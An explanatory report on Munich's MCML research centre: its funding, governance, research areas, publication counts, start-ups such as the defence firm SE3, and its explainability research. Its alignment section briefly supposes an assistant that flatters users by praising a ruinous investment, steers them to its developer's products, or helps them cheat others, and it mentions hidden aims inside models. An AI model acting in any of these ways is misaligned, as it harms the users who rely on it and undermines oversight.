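# The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML): founding, research agenda and trustworthy-AI work

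## What is the MCML, and who founded, funds and runs it?

The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) is a research centre run by Munich's two large universities, Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München (LMU) and the Technical University of Munich (TUM). They founded it in 2018 with a four-year federal grant. Since July 2022, the German federal government and the state of Bavaria have funded it jointly, with no end date. MCML is one of six AI competence centres that the federal government supports as a national network. Official English texts also call them "centres of excellence".

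Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a computer program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote down. To build a program that finds tumours in scans, engineers collect thousands of scans that doctors have already labelled. They run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels, and then apply the model to new scans. LMU's *New AI project gets underway* (2019), which presented the centre, explains that a wider range of examples generally makes the patterns more dependable. The drawback of this method is that nobody has written down a reason for any single output.

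Trustworthy AI addresses that drawback. It is the umbrella term for work on whether people can understand a model, rely on it and use it without harm. Explainability, which many researchers call interpretability, is how well people can find out why a model gave a certain output. Robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs or training data change, for instance when a hospital buys a different scanner. Reliability is how far users can count on an output. It depends on accurate confidence estimates as well as low error rates, so about 70% of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence should be right.

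### The first grant

MCML grew out of a machine learning programme that the federal research ministry (BMBF until 2025, BMFTR since) started in 2018. The ministry chose four sites for new centres: Berlin, Dortmund with Sankt Augustin, Munich and Tübingen. It wanted the centres to produce practical applications, according to TU Berlin (2018), and planned to give them an important role in a national AI strategy that it had announced but not yet published.

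The funding was modest. Berlin received about €8.5 million over four years, backdated to 1 August 2018. *Tübingen erhält Kompetenzzentrum für Maschinelles Lernen* (2018), from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that Tübingen received about €6.6 million from 1 October, initially also for four years. When the Munich centre launched publicly in January 2019, LMU put the centre's funding at €7.5 million over four years. TUM, the other partner, gave the same figure in its release *Munich Center for Machine Learning launched*, but described it as the total for all the centres, which cannot be right because Berlin alone received more.

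In 2022 both universities described MCML as founded in 2018 "as one of six" centres, but only four were new that year. By November 2019 the federal government was also counting two others, a centre in Dresden and Leipzig and the much older German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI).

MCML started with 15 teams from data science, computer science and statistics. Thomas Seidl, who holds LMU's chair for database systems and data mining, coordinated them. Daniel Cremers, a computer vision researcher at TUM, and Bernd Bischl, a statistician at LMU, were joint coordinators, and all three still lead the centre. Divided evenly, the grant gave each team €125,000 a year, enough for one or two researchers. So in its first years MCML mostly connected chairs that Munich already had.

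The founders promised to do basic research and to transfer methods to companies and other sciences. Bischl said machine learning needed automated modelling, open-source software and explainability to reach everyday practice. Explainability was therefore part of the plan at the launch, well before any European law on AI existed.

### From a project to a standing budget

The centres took most of three years to move from project grants, which end on a fixed date, to institutional funding, which is a standing yearly budget. In a progress report on its AI strategy, Germany's federal government (Bundesregierung, 2019) planned to double the centres' funding by 2022. The centres had already submitted expansion plans for scientific review.

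The decisive agreement came on 13 November 2020 from the Joint Science Conference (GWK), the body in which federal and state ministers settle joint research funding. It covered the five centres based at universities, and DFKI's development continued on a separate track. The terms appear in the GWK's *Bund und Länder stärken die Förderung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020):

- Each centre first had to pass a scientific review.
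- The federal government and the centre's home state each pay half.
- The federal half is at most €50 million a year for all five centres, with a ceiling for each centre of between €7.5 million and €12.5 million.
- The home state provides a matching amount.

The ministers planned to start the new funding on 1 January 2022, but it began on 1 July 2022. A federal-state committee had set the amounts only on 17 December 2021, after the review. Each centre was to receive between €19.2 million and €22 million a year from 2023, according to *Multi-Million funding for AI research “Made In Berlin”*, a release from BIFOLD, the Berlin centre.

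MCML's budget is €19.6 million a year, out of up to €100 million for the centres together, according to LMU's *Great success for AI research in Munich* (2022) and TUM's *Big coup for AI research in Munich* (2022). With an even split, the federal government and Bavaria pay €9.8 million each.

This is about ten times the yearly rate of the first grant, although some of the increase may have come before July 2022 if the government carried out its planned doubling. The centre had also grown to more than 50 research groups, so average funding per group rose about threefold, from €125,000 a year to a little under €400,000, before deducting any central costs. That is a large sum for a university chair, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of training a large AI model from scratch.

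The "positive evaluation" in the universities' announcements is limited evidence of quality. The reviewers were judging whether centres deserved a permanent budget, which is a higher bar than for a project grant. But all five university centres passed, so the result can't be used to rank MCML against the others, and neither university gave the reviewers' criteria or criticisms. The ministry's stated reasons for permanent funding were mostly about planning. Mario Brandenburg, then a parliamentary state secretary there, said it would let researchers take on longer and more complex work. He also expected start-ups and faster application of research in return.

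### What "permanent" commits the funders to

"Permanent" means that the funding has no end date, but the two governments can almost certainly still change it. German federal-state agreements in this field rest on Article 91b of the constitution, which allows the two levels to fund research and teaching together, and similar agreements leave parliaments in charge of the money. For example, the preamble of the permanent agreement on university teaching, the GWK's *Innovation in der Hochschullehre* (2026), makes the whole arrangement conditional on the legislatures providing the funds. The general agreement that set up the GWK's work already has a termination clause, and a reform proposal before Bremen's state government (Rathaus Bremen, 2026) would specify more precisely how a single partner can withdraw by giving notice.

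Neither text governs MCML directly, but both indicate the usual terms, under which a future Bundestag or Bavarian parliament could cut the budget without breaking any promise. The funding is also split evenly, and each side is supposed to match the other's contribution, so a cut by Bavaria could easily lead to a cut by the federal government too.

The federal-state committee that set the centres' funding amounts in 2021 is still responsible for overseeing their development, according to BIFOLD, and could presumably change the amounts after a later evaluation. The announcements of 2020 and 2022 give no date for the next review and no consequence for failing it.

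Federal policy currently points towards expansion, with conditions. The federal and state governments' AI roadmap, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), lists MCML among the six centres that are to become "KI-Spitzenzentren" (top AI centres) with more emphasis on application. An official from Lower Saxony's science ministry had already described this upgrade as one of three federal flagship AI measures under way, according to the Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Niederschrift über die 59. Sitzung* (2026).

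The roadmap gives the top centres a share in some ambitious targets:

- access to a powerful general-purpose model in Germany by 2027
- at least three specialised AI systems by 2029
- a frontier model with German participation by 2030

It attaches no sum to MCML, and a footnote makes every federal measure depend on available budget money.

Bavaria's half of the funding is harder to trace. In October 2025 Florian von Brunn, a Social Democrat in the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government to list its AI research spending by year and recipient. He also asked how much went to safety, to compare it with the one third that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has called for. The state's digital minister, Mehring (2025), replied in *Bayerische KI-Sicherheitsstrategie* that the science ministry had put about €360 million into AI measures under Bavaria's technology programme from 2020 to 2025.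 Mehring gave no amount for MCML and no overall share for safety.

The best guide to MCML's funding is therefore the 2022 figure of €19.6 million, and funding may or may not have kept up with wages since. The centre is still hiring, and its *Call for Fully Funded PhD Positions 2027* opened on 11 November 2026.

### Who decides what

The funders set the size of the budget and the general conditions, and the universities appoint the professors. Mehring, speaking for Bavaria's government, said the science ministry had not steered any of the state's 134 new AI professorships towards safety, because under academic freedom only a university can define the subject of a chair.

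Four directors, two from each university, hold the main authority within MCML. Bischl and Seidl, who is also the centre's spokesperson, come from LMU. Cremers and Daniel Rückert, who works on AI in medicine, come from TUM. In July 2022 the centre had four spokespersons: Bischl, Cremers, Seidl and Laura Leal-Taixé, a TUM professor of computer vision. Rückert is now a director and Leal-Taixé is not, which keeps the balance between the universities.

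Two managing directors work with them. Elke Achtert at LMU oversees administration and is the main contact for the centre's scientists. Alexandra Stang does administrative work at TUM and handles academic partnerships, according to MCML's *Board of Directors*. A management team runs daily operations.

Three other bodies influence how the centre is run, though none appears to have the final say, judging by the published descriptions. The strategy board looks for new opportunities and works on them with the directors. Junior representatives raise the concerns of the many junior members with the directors and the management team. The scientific advisory board advises the directors and the strategy board on the centre's overall development.

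MCML describes its *Scientific Advisory Board* as a panel of international scientists and industry representatives, and lists seven members. Michael Bronstein of Oxford, Tina Eliassi-Rad of Northeastern University, Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich and Cordelia Schmid of the French research institute Inria come from universities or public research, though Schmid also has a post at Google. Gemma Garriga of Google, Dagmar Schuller of the audio analysis company audEERING and Alex Smola of the start-up Boson AI come from industry. Several members know first-hand how large companies build models, which is useful to a university centre. The board's role is advisory, so the directors can presumably reject its advice.

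MCML publishes little about how its directors divide €19.6 million among the groups. Its *Governance and Boards* describes each body in a sentence or two, with no voting rules, terms of office or procedure for allocating money. This matters particularly for trustworthy AI. Neither government appears to earmark any of the budget for it, so MCML's spending on it depends on which professors the universities appoint and which projects the directors support.

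### MCML among the six centres

*Network of German Centres of Excellence for AI Research* (2025), the federal government's entry in an OECD database, lists the other members of the network as BIFOLD (Berlin), the Tübingen AI Center, the Lamarr Institute (Dortmund, Bonn and Sankt Augustin), ScaDS.AI (Dresden and Leipzig) and DFKI. MCML's yearly budget of €19.6 million is similar to Berlin's €22 million and Tübingen's nearly €20 million, the last figure coming from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Permanent funding for AI competence centers in Germany*. These figures leave out other income, which varies more. Tübingen's researchers, for example, also expected to benefit from a €100 million private donation for a new institute alongside their centre, according to the profiles in idw's *Die Kompetenzzentren im Überblick*. DFKI is a different kind of organisation, a non-profit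 public-private partnership that dates from 1988. In 2021 it had about 1,480 people, 400 projects and a financial volume of €76.3 million, almost four times MCML's permanent budget. The six centres compete for much the same researchers, but they also meet as a network, most recently at a summit in Stuttgart on 7 and 8 October 2026 (MCML, 2026).

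## What does the MCML study, and how much of it concerns AI safety?

MCML covers most of machine learning, from mathematical theory to cancer detection. A fair amount of this work is about whether people can understand and rely on models. Work on the risks of very capable AI systems is much rarer and comes from individual members who chose the subject themselves.

### The three research areas

Area A, Foundations of Machine Learning, covers statistics and explainability, mathematics, and computational methods, according to MCML's *Research Activities*. Its aim is to produce methods that researchers in any field can use. One example is probly, a Python package described in MCML's *One Toolbox for Many Kinds of Uncertainty* (2026). Most models return a prediction with little information about how uncertain it is. Probly collects many techniques for converting an existing model into one that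 also reports its uncertainty. A hospital could, in principle, use it with a model that reads scans to pick out those a doctor should check again. Paul Hofman, Maximilian Muschalik, Eyke Hüllermeier and six colleagues built the package, and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, chose it for a talk in December 2026.

Area B covers perception, vision and natural language processing, or programs that interpret images, sound and text. Philipp Mondorf and Barbara Plank, for instance, studied whether language models reason like people. MCML introduces their work with two conditional sentences. Most people accept the first, "If it rains, the streets will be wet." The second begins "If the moon is made of cheese." Textbook logic counts any such sentence as true because its first half is false, but few people judge sentences that way. A model trained on human writing could follow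 textbook logic or judge the sentence as most people do.

Area C develops machine learning for particular fields. Medicine is the most visible, and Albrecht, in *Advancing Research in AI and Machine Learning*, also names biology, geography, the social sciences and ethics. According to MCML's *News*, Julia Schnabel's research explores whether a routine X-ray, such as one for a broken rib, could reveal cancer before symptoms appear. Albrecht also describes a project on eye disease. People who are losing their sight often compensate, for example by squinting, so they can live with cataracts or glaucoma for months or even years without treatment. Jesse Grootjen, a doctoral researcher at LMU, studies how these habits show up in eye movements, so that a model could detect the disease earlier.

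Researchers in all three areas work on trustworthy AI, although explainability formally belongs to area A. David Bani-Harouni, Nassir Navab and colleagues, who come from medical computing, trained language models to give a confidence estimate with an answer. A paper on accent bias in audio language models, a typical area B subject, won an Outstanding Paper Award in November 2026 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. The Lamarr Institute, another of the six AI competence centres, instead lists "Trustworthy AI" as a separate research area on the website that carries Winter's *ELLIS Unit NRW Launches Scientific Collaboration at Kick-off Event* (2026).

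MCML's arrangement has a practical advantage, since people who study a model's errors often work next to the people who want to use it. But it also makes the total amount of safety work hard to measure. Of the first ten NeurIPS 2026 papers that MCML (2026) lists, one is about interpretability and two are about uncertainty. The other seven range from laser scanning to the training of image generators. Ten papers are too few to estimate a share, but they suggest that safety-related work is a substantial minority.

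### Members and publications

Counts of MCML's members differ mostly because they come from different years. Albrecht's undated article gives around 60 professors and over 330 junior researchers. MCML's *About* gives more than 70 principal investigators (PIs) and associates, with over 350 junior members. It is also undated, but it uses the federal research ministry's old name, so it probably dates from 2025 or earlier. The November 2026 call for PhD applicants gives nearly 90 PIs. The radiologist Lisa Adams and the computational biologist Ewa Szczurek both joined as PIs that autumn.

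The figure of 70 also includes associates, while the figure of 90 covers only PIs, so the real growth may be larger than it looks. For its yearly statistics, MCML counts "active members", meaning anyone, senior or junior, who contributed to at least one MCML-affiliated publication that year, including people who joined or left during it. This count can be higher than the number of members on any one day because it includes people who have left, or lower because it omits new doctoral students who haven't published yet.

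If the budget is still €19.6 million, it now comes to about €220,000 a year for each PI.

Publications have grown much faster than membership. The table gives the yearly totals from MCML's *Top Tier Work*, which cover highly ranked conferences and leading journals, plus the latest NeurIPS figure.

| Year | Publications at top venues | Of these, at NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 23 | 4 |
| 2022 | 101 | 15 |
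| 2023 | 187 | 21 |
| 2024 | 376 | 31 |
| 2025 | 595 | 56 |
| 2026 | 442 by early September | 110 (not yet in the total) |

MCML's 595 publications in 2025 include 285 papers in the main programme of a conference, 166 journal articles and 120 workshop papers, which are usually shorter and go through lighter review. At NeurIPS 2026, 94 of its 110 papers are in the main programme, compared with 42 of 56 the year before. Together with the EMNLP papers, these bring MCML's main-programme total for 2026 to more than 400, up from 285 in 2025. The big conferences have also been accepting more papers, however.

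MCML revises these figures after publishing them. On 23 October 2026 MCML (2026) announced 47 papers at EMNLP, five of them at workshops. A month later MCML had updated the announcement to 63 papers, 18 of them at workshops, and the number in the main programme had fallen from 31 to 30. The NeurIPS count dates from 4 December, two days before the conference opened, and could also change.

### What makes a paper an MCML paper

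MCML counts publications by its members, whoever paid for the work. Nearly all the senior authors hold a university chair, with its own staff and budget, and many have other grants. Albrecht reports that almost a third of the professors are involved in the AI professorships of Bavaria's €5.5 billion technology programme, which is separate from the state's half of MCML's budget. Vincent Fortuin, an MCML PI, won a European Research Council grant in September 2026 for work on reliable AI with small amounts of data. The European Union pays for that project, but the resulting papers may well appear in MCML's totals.

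Co-authorship further complicates the count. The NeurIPS list includes a paper on pretraining image models with artificial noise by Ching Lam Choi, Antonio Torralba, Phillip Isola and Stefanie Jegelka. Jegelka is a professor at TUM, but Torralba and Isola are at MIT, which has at least as strong a claim to the paper. MCML also publishes papers jointly with the other German centres, so adding up the centres' totals would count some papers twice.

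MCML's research must also draw on a lot of other money. The center's yearly budget comes to about €33,000 for each top-tier publication of 2025. That would not pay one doctoral researcher for a year, and the budget also has to cover administration, events and papers at lesser venues.

MCML still contributes by paying for positions and bringing together people who might otherwise never have met. But the publication totals don't show how many of the papers would have appeared without it. The best evidence would be a comparison with similar Munich chairs outside MCML, or at least a list of papers whose main authors were on its payroll.

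### PhD positions, exchanges and industry

MCML's contribution is easiest to see in training, where it runs a joint call for doctoral positions every year. In the current round, applications close on 7 December 2026, interviews run from mid-December to early February, and successful candidates start on 1 July 2027. MCML offers three years of full funding on the standard public-sector pay scale. Applicants need a master's degree with a grade of 2.0 or better on the German scale, where 1.0 is the best. Successful candidates will have offices at LMU or TUM, so even these students work day to day as part of a university chair.

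Members can also work abroad for a few months through the AI X-Change Program. Rickmer Schulte, an LMU doctoral student in statistics, worked in Emmanuel Candès's group at Stanford from April to August 2026. According to MCML, Abdurahman Maarouf spent three months at Princeton in 2025, after a guest lecture in Munich led to the visit.

MCML organises "Industry Pitch Talks", at which researchers present their work on a company's premises. Recent hosts include the aircraft engine maker MTU Aero Engines and, according to MCML's *News*, the electronics company Rohde & Schwarz. In September 2026 MCML and UnternehmerTUM, TUM's centre for entrepreneurship, brought researchers together with medium-sized German firms. There are also career fairs, a start-up meetup and workshops for schools.

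MCML presents several start-ups as "impact projects". At the German AI centres' summit in October 2026, Daniel Cremers named RobCo, Ecologic Computing, Portabiles, DeepScenario and SE3 Labs. Three former robotics students at TUM founded RobCo, which makes industrial robots, and TUM counts it as the university's 24th "unicorn", a start-up worth more than a billion dollars. A founder's link to an MCML professor is good evidence that the centre's members train capable people, but weaker evidence that MCML's money made the company possible.

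### SE3 and German defence technology

SE3 is the most sensitive of these companies because it sells to armed forces. Lukas Köstler, Simon Klenk and Cremers founded it, according to Tech.eu (2026). Köstler and Klenk had done research in Cremers's department at TUM. UnternehmerTUM and TUM Venture Labs also supported the company, according to TUM (2026), so its institutional origins are mainly at that university.

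The product gives drones, robots and other autonomous systems a three-dimensional model of their surroundings so they can respond to changes. MCML's *SE3 Labs Co-Founded by Daniel Cremers Featured in Handelsblatt* (2026) describes it as software that works with any hardware. Lunden (2026), in *SE3 Labs unveils its spatial AI tools for defence*, instead describes its core as a piece of the company's own hardware, mounted on the drone or vehicle. An adapted language model lets operators ask the system questions in ordinary language. Köstler's goal is a machine that can answer questions about a place, including a battlefield, as well as a person with the same data could.

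SE3 told Lunden that the German armed forces use its system "continuously" and that it is also in use in Ukraine and with other allied forces. The company had raised €5.5 million by June 2026 and announced another $30 million in November. The New York Times covered SE3 in a report on Germany's defence start-ups, which MCML publicised in *SE3 Labs Co-Founded by Daniel Cremers Featured in the New York Times* (2026).

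Cremers is both a director of MCML and SE3's chief science officer. Holding two such posts is common in German engineering and makes it easier to turn research into products. But it also gives one of the four directors of a publicly funded centre a stake in military AI. Robustness is especially important there, because a drone that misreads its surroundings in a war can kill the wrong people.

### The European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence

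In November 2026 MCML became part of a much larger project, the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI). The European Commission chose ELAI to test a "virtual" institute for frontier and fundamental AI research, whose members work at many sites instead of moving to one campus. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers and a partner in the project, reports in *Strengthening Europe's Leadership in AI through Research Excellence* that ELAI launched on 17 November with 17 sites and 33 institutions in 17 countries.

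ELAI could give Munich's researchers closer partners and a say in European projects that no single university could manage. It is still a pilot and has no results yet. One more institution will also be able to count its joint papers as its own output.

### How far the agenda reaches advanced AI

AI safety, in the narrower sense, deals with systems capable enough to do serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting against the wishes of the people responsible for them. Alignment is the part of the field that tries to make systems do what their developers or users intend. Neither appears among MCML's three areas. MCML's guide to research topics has about thirty entries, including "Interpretability and Trustworthy AI", "Privacy and Security" and "Ethics and Law in AI", but none for AI safety or alignment. These descriptions also contain no official position on the risks of advanced AI.

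How much safety research MCML does therefore depends on how safety research is defined. One of its NeurIPS papers, by Kirill Bykov, Zeynep Akata and two colleagues, is about polysemanticity, where a single unit in a neural network responds to several unrelated concepts. Anyone looking for a hidden aim inside a model has to deal with this. On a broad definition, the paper is safety research, and so is much of MCML's work on explanation and uncertainty. On a stricter definition, the paper would count only if its method were shown to help detect or prevent dangerous behaviour in a capable model.

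Money explains only part of the gap, because doctoral students can do much alignment research on university computers, using models that anyone can download. The universities' choice of professors probably matters more.

Some researchers work directly on alignment. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann wrote a position paper for ICML 2026, another leading machine learning conference, on the "dual use" of alignment methods, meaning their use for harmful ends as well as good ones. For example, a government could take the training that makes a chatbot refuse to help build a bomb and use it to make the chatbot refuse to discuss a massacre. Nothing in the mathematics separates the two cases. Most technologies are dual-use, and censors already have simpler tools. These points count against stopping alignment research, which would leave the bomb problem unsolved, but they are a weaker reason to ignore the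 danger, because people usually notice a blocked website, while a slanted answer can look like any other.

Benjamin Lange, an MCML PI, approaches alignment through ethics and law. Lange's "AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation" won the Best Paper Award for Law and Policy at the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society in October 2026. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee or lawyer, whom the law requires to put another person's interests first. This matters for alignment because an assistant can follow every instruction and still serve its user badly, for example by praising a ruinous investment or steering the user towards its developer's products.

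Any fiduciary approach to AI has to specify who owes the duty. A court can't fine a model or take away its licence, so the duty would have to fall on the company, which also has shareholders to satisfy. That conflict looks manageable, since asset managers have shareholders too and the law still holds them to duties towards their clients. Harm to outsiders is a harder problem, because a perfectly loyal assistant might help its user cheat other people. Loyalty would therefore need limits like those that professional rules set for lawyers.

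Björn Ommer, a PI who works on image generation, has been MCML's most visible member in the public debate. In an interview with the radio station WDR 5 on 15 September 2026, Ommer called for external review of AI systems and for Europe to have its own models. Handelsblatt and n-tv featured Ommer later that month in reports on AI risk, after a researcher's resignation from the US developer Anthropic had set off a wider argument. The case for external review is strong, because a company that has spent billions on a model has reasons to overlook its faults. The value of a review would depend on access, though, since examiners who can only type questions into a finished product will miss problems that the training records would reveal. European models might make access easier to secure, but they would also add to the number of competing developers. Ommer's proposals are personal, and MCML's report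 of the interview does not present them as the centre's policy.

Franziska Boenisch, who works on privacy and security, joined MCML in December 2026, strengthening a subject already in the topic guide. This work has immediate uses, because even a model with limited abilities can expose patients or customers if it leaks its training data.

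## Can the MCML's methods explain what a model does?

MCML's members work on explainability in two ways. Many study a trained model by changing its inputs and recording how the outputs change. This works for any model, even one whose owner keeps its inner workings secret. Others build models whose calculations people can follow. These models can give exact explanations, but their developers have to choose the design before training and may lose some accuracy.

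### Sharing a prediction among its inputs

The best-known way to explain a trained model comes from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Researchers apply his rule to models, treating the input features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of a disease from two features, A and B. The estimate is 10% with neither feature known, 30% with only A, 20% with only B, and 60% with both. Together the features add 50 percentage points, and the problem is how many to credit to A.

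That depends on which feature comes first. If A does, it adds 20 points (from 10% to 30%) and B adds the other 30. If B comes first, it adds 10 points and A adds 40. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, so A's is (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 points and B's is (30 + 10) / 2 = 20.

For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φ(i) = Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / [n × C(n − 1, |S|)]

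The sum runs over every group S of the other features, where |S| is the number of features in the group and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. The term v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S. With two features, each difference has a weight of one half, as in the example.

The rule is appealing because it is the only one that satisfies all four of the reasonable conditions set out in *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024). The shares must add up to the total. Features that always contribute equally must get equal shares, and a feature that never changes the output must get nothing. If a model is the sum of two smaller ones, each feature's share must be the sum of its shares in those two models.

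But the shares leave something out. A adds 20 points on its own and B adds 10, so if they acted independently the estimate with both would be 40%. It is 60%. The extra 20 points are the interaction between A and B:

60 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 20

Shapley's rule splits these points evenly, adding 10 to each feature's value, so the user never sees them separately. Another model could give 10% with neither feature, 40% with A alone, 30% with B alone and 60% with both. Its Shapley values are also 30 for A and 20 for B, but it has no interaction. For a patient with both features, removing A lowers the estimate by 40 points in the original model and by 30 in the other one.

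### What shapiq adds

shapiq is a free Python package that computes these interactions, for pairs of features or larger groups. It comes from Eyke Hüllermeier's group at LMU with partners in Warsaw, Bielefeld and Paderborn. Two of the six authors, Hüllermeier and Maximilian Muschalik, list MCML as an affiliation. The widely used older package, shap, mostly stops at single features.

The main difficulty is the amount of computation. An exact calculation requires the model's output for every possible group of features, which means 65,536 groups for 16 features and more than a billion for 30. shapiq therefore includes 14 methods that estimate the values from a sample of groups, as well as exact calculation for small problems.

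Muschalik and colleagues first tested how well explanations of different complexity reproduce a model's outputs. In the example above, the single values imply an estimate of 40% with A alone, but the model gives 30%. Adding the interaction reproduces all four outputs exactly. On real machine learning tasks, explanations that included pairs also reproduced the outputs much better than single values alone, though some models required bigger groups.

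They then compared the estimation methods on 100 benchmark problems, and no method was best on all of them. Methods that fit a regression to the sampled groups did best at explaining individual predictions. Methods that sort the groups by size did best at estimating the value of each piece of training data, probably because more data usually helps, so a group's size matters a lot.

These are good tests of whether the numbers are right, but they don't show that anyone can use the numbers. Sixteen features form 120 pairs, and Muschalik and colleagues warn that users may misread explanations that contain too much information.

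### How outside explanations mislead

The example also left out how to hide a feature from a model that expects a value for it. The usual solution is to fill in values from other people's records and average the model's outputs. If the features are correlated, this creates people who could hardly exist, such as a man 1.95 metres tall who weighs 40 kilograms. The training data includes nobody like him, so the model's output for him is little better than a guess, but it counts as much in the average as any other.

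This is extrapolation, one of the problems covered in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020). None of the nine authors lists MCML as an affiliation. But Bernd Bischl, the last author, was already one of the centre's coordinators, and the paper acknowledges a grant from the federal research ministry, which was funding the centre at the time.

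shapiq lets users fill in only values that fit the rest of the record. That avoids impossible people but creates another problem. A feature that the model never uses can now get credit, because its value gives away something about a feature that the model does use. Which option is better depends on whether the user wants to know about the model or about the world.

Molnar and colleagues show how much this choice of question matters. They trained a model to predict a random number from 20 random features, so there was nothing to learn. Shapley-based scores showed that the model relied on several of the features. Another common method shuffles one feature at a time in new data and measures how much the errors grow. By that measure, every feature was irrelevant. Both results are correct, because the model used those features even though they didn't help it predict new data.

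Mistaking an association for a cause is probably the most dangerous mistake in medicine. A model may well predict a higher risk of heart attack for people who take blood pressure tablets, because people with high blood pressure take them. An accurate explanation would then show that taking the tablets raises the estimate. A patient who stopped taking them in response could be in danger, even though neither the model nor the explanation was wrong.

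Molnar and colleagues also recommend trying a simple model first. They cite research on fetal growth abnormalities in which neural networks and other complex models did no better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method that is easy to interpret. Such cases don't require a separate explanation method.

### Where the error in a plot comes from

Even a suitable method gives only an estimate. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) studies two kinds of plot that show how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. All four authors work at LMU and belong to MCML.

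To draw a partial dependence plot, the software sets the feature to the same value for everyone, averages the predictions and repeats this for other values. This can require the model to extrapolate. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots avoid most of that extrapolation. The software divides the feature's range into short intervals, measures how predictions change across each interval using only the people whose values fall within it, and adds up the changes.

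Heiß and colleagues divide the error in either plot into four parts. Model bias means that the model is systematically wrong about the world, and model variance is the part that depends on which training data it happened to get. Estimation bias and estimation variance are the systematic and random errors in drawing the curve from limited data. The expected squared error is then:

(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

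This helps to settle a dispute about which data to use for the plots. Some practitioners use the training data because there is more of it, while others insist on data held out from training, in case the model has memorised its training examples. Held-out data is cleaner in theory, but in the simulations, using training data added almost no bias to partial dependence plots, and the smaller held-out sets made both kinds of plot noisier.

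ALE plots were affected most. For one feature in a deliberately overfitted model, with 1,250 data points in total, the variance was 0.10 on training data and 0.53 on held-out data. The held-out variance was higher because a fifth of the data is only 250 points, or two or three for each of about 100 intervals. Cross-validation, which trains several models on different parts of the data and averages their curves, often gave the lowest variance.

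The results also show how much error extrapolation can cause. In one simulation, two features had a correlation of 0.9. For one of them, a well-tuned model's partial dependence plot had a squared error of 0.30 on held-out data, while the ALE plot's error was 0.05, measured against ALE's own true curve. Nearly all of the partial dependence plot's error came from bias, so computing the plot with more data would hardly have reduced it.

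The simulations cover only two types of model and a few features, so the advice to use training data may not hold for very different problems. But the advice is specific, and anyone with a similar model can apply it immediately.

### A classifier that shows its cases

Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, took the other approach and built an image classifier that people can follow from the start. All four authors belong to TUM's medical imaging laboratory and to MCML. SIC bases its decisions on comparisons with known cases:

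1. A neural network converts the new image into 128 numbers and replaces any negative ones with zero.
2. SIC compares these numbers with those of three "support" images for each class. They are real training images. The software sorts each class into three clusters and picks the image closest to the centre of each.
3. For each class, SIC adds up the three similarity scores, scaled by a fixed number, and adds a constant. The total determines how likely the class is.
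4. SIC traces the total back to the pixels. It uses a special type of network, called B-cos, whose calculation for any one image reduces to a single weighted sum. Each pixel therefore has an exact contribution.

A doctor checking a chest X-ray would see the three support images for "lung opacity" (a cloudy area that can indicate pneumonia) and how similar each one is to the new X-ray. Highlighting would mark the parts of each image that mattered.

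The table compares SIC's accuracy with that of an ordinary network of the same type and of ProtoPNet, an earlier transparent classifier.

| Task | Ordinary network | SIC | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity in chest X-rays | 79.8% | 79.1% | 78.7% |
| Objects in everyday photos | 96.7% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| Dog breeds | 87.2% | 83.5% | 74.7% |

Transparency barely reduced accuracy on two of the three tasks. On the third, identifying dog breeds, SIC made about 29% more errors than the ordinary network, so transparency may reduce accuracy more where classes are numerous and look alike. On the X-ray task, the only medical one, both SIC and the ordinary network misclassify roughly one image in five, averaged over the two classes. That error rate is a bigger obstacle to using either than a lack of explanations.

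Wolf and colleagues prove that SIC's explanations meet six formal conditions, one of which is that the pixel contributions add up to the score. The proof treats the weights as fixed for a given image, but they change when the image changes. The highlighting therefore explains one image's score exactly but doesn't reliably show what would happen if part of the image were different. In a test with artificial birds that measured whether removing the most important parts lowered the score as expected, SIC scored 0.72 out of 1, while BagNet, a simpler transparent model, scored 0.76.

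The explanations did reveal faults. In the photo task, they strongly highlighted the keyboard in one support image for "monitor", so the model had partly learned to recognise desks. In the X-ray task, they highlighted almost all of one support image, and its numbers were very close to those of a support image from the opposite class. Wolf and colleagues concluded that the model had not yet learned to separate the two classes well. An accuracy figure alone would have shown neither problem. But Wolf and colleagues had developed the model themselves, and they did not test whether doctors would notice the same problems.

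### Do explanations help doctors?

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested explanations on 101 radiologists in the United States. The two authors who list MCML as an affiliation are Stefan Feuerriegel, an MCML PI at LMU, and Boj Friedrich Hoppe, a radiologist at LMU's hospital.

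Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The study randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, and left the model's mistakes uncorrected. The advice was a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short comments, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

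| Advice | Gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) | GPT-4's own accuracy | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% for the top choice | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% | 30% |

Only step-by-step reasoning was clearly better than working alone. It also beat the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points, but the interval ran from 0.3 to 14.2, so the true advantage could be tiny.

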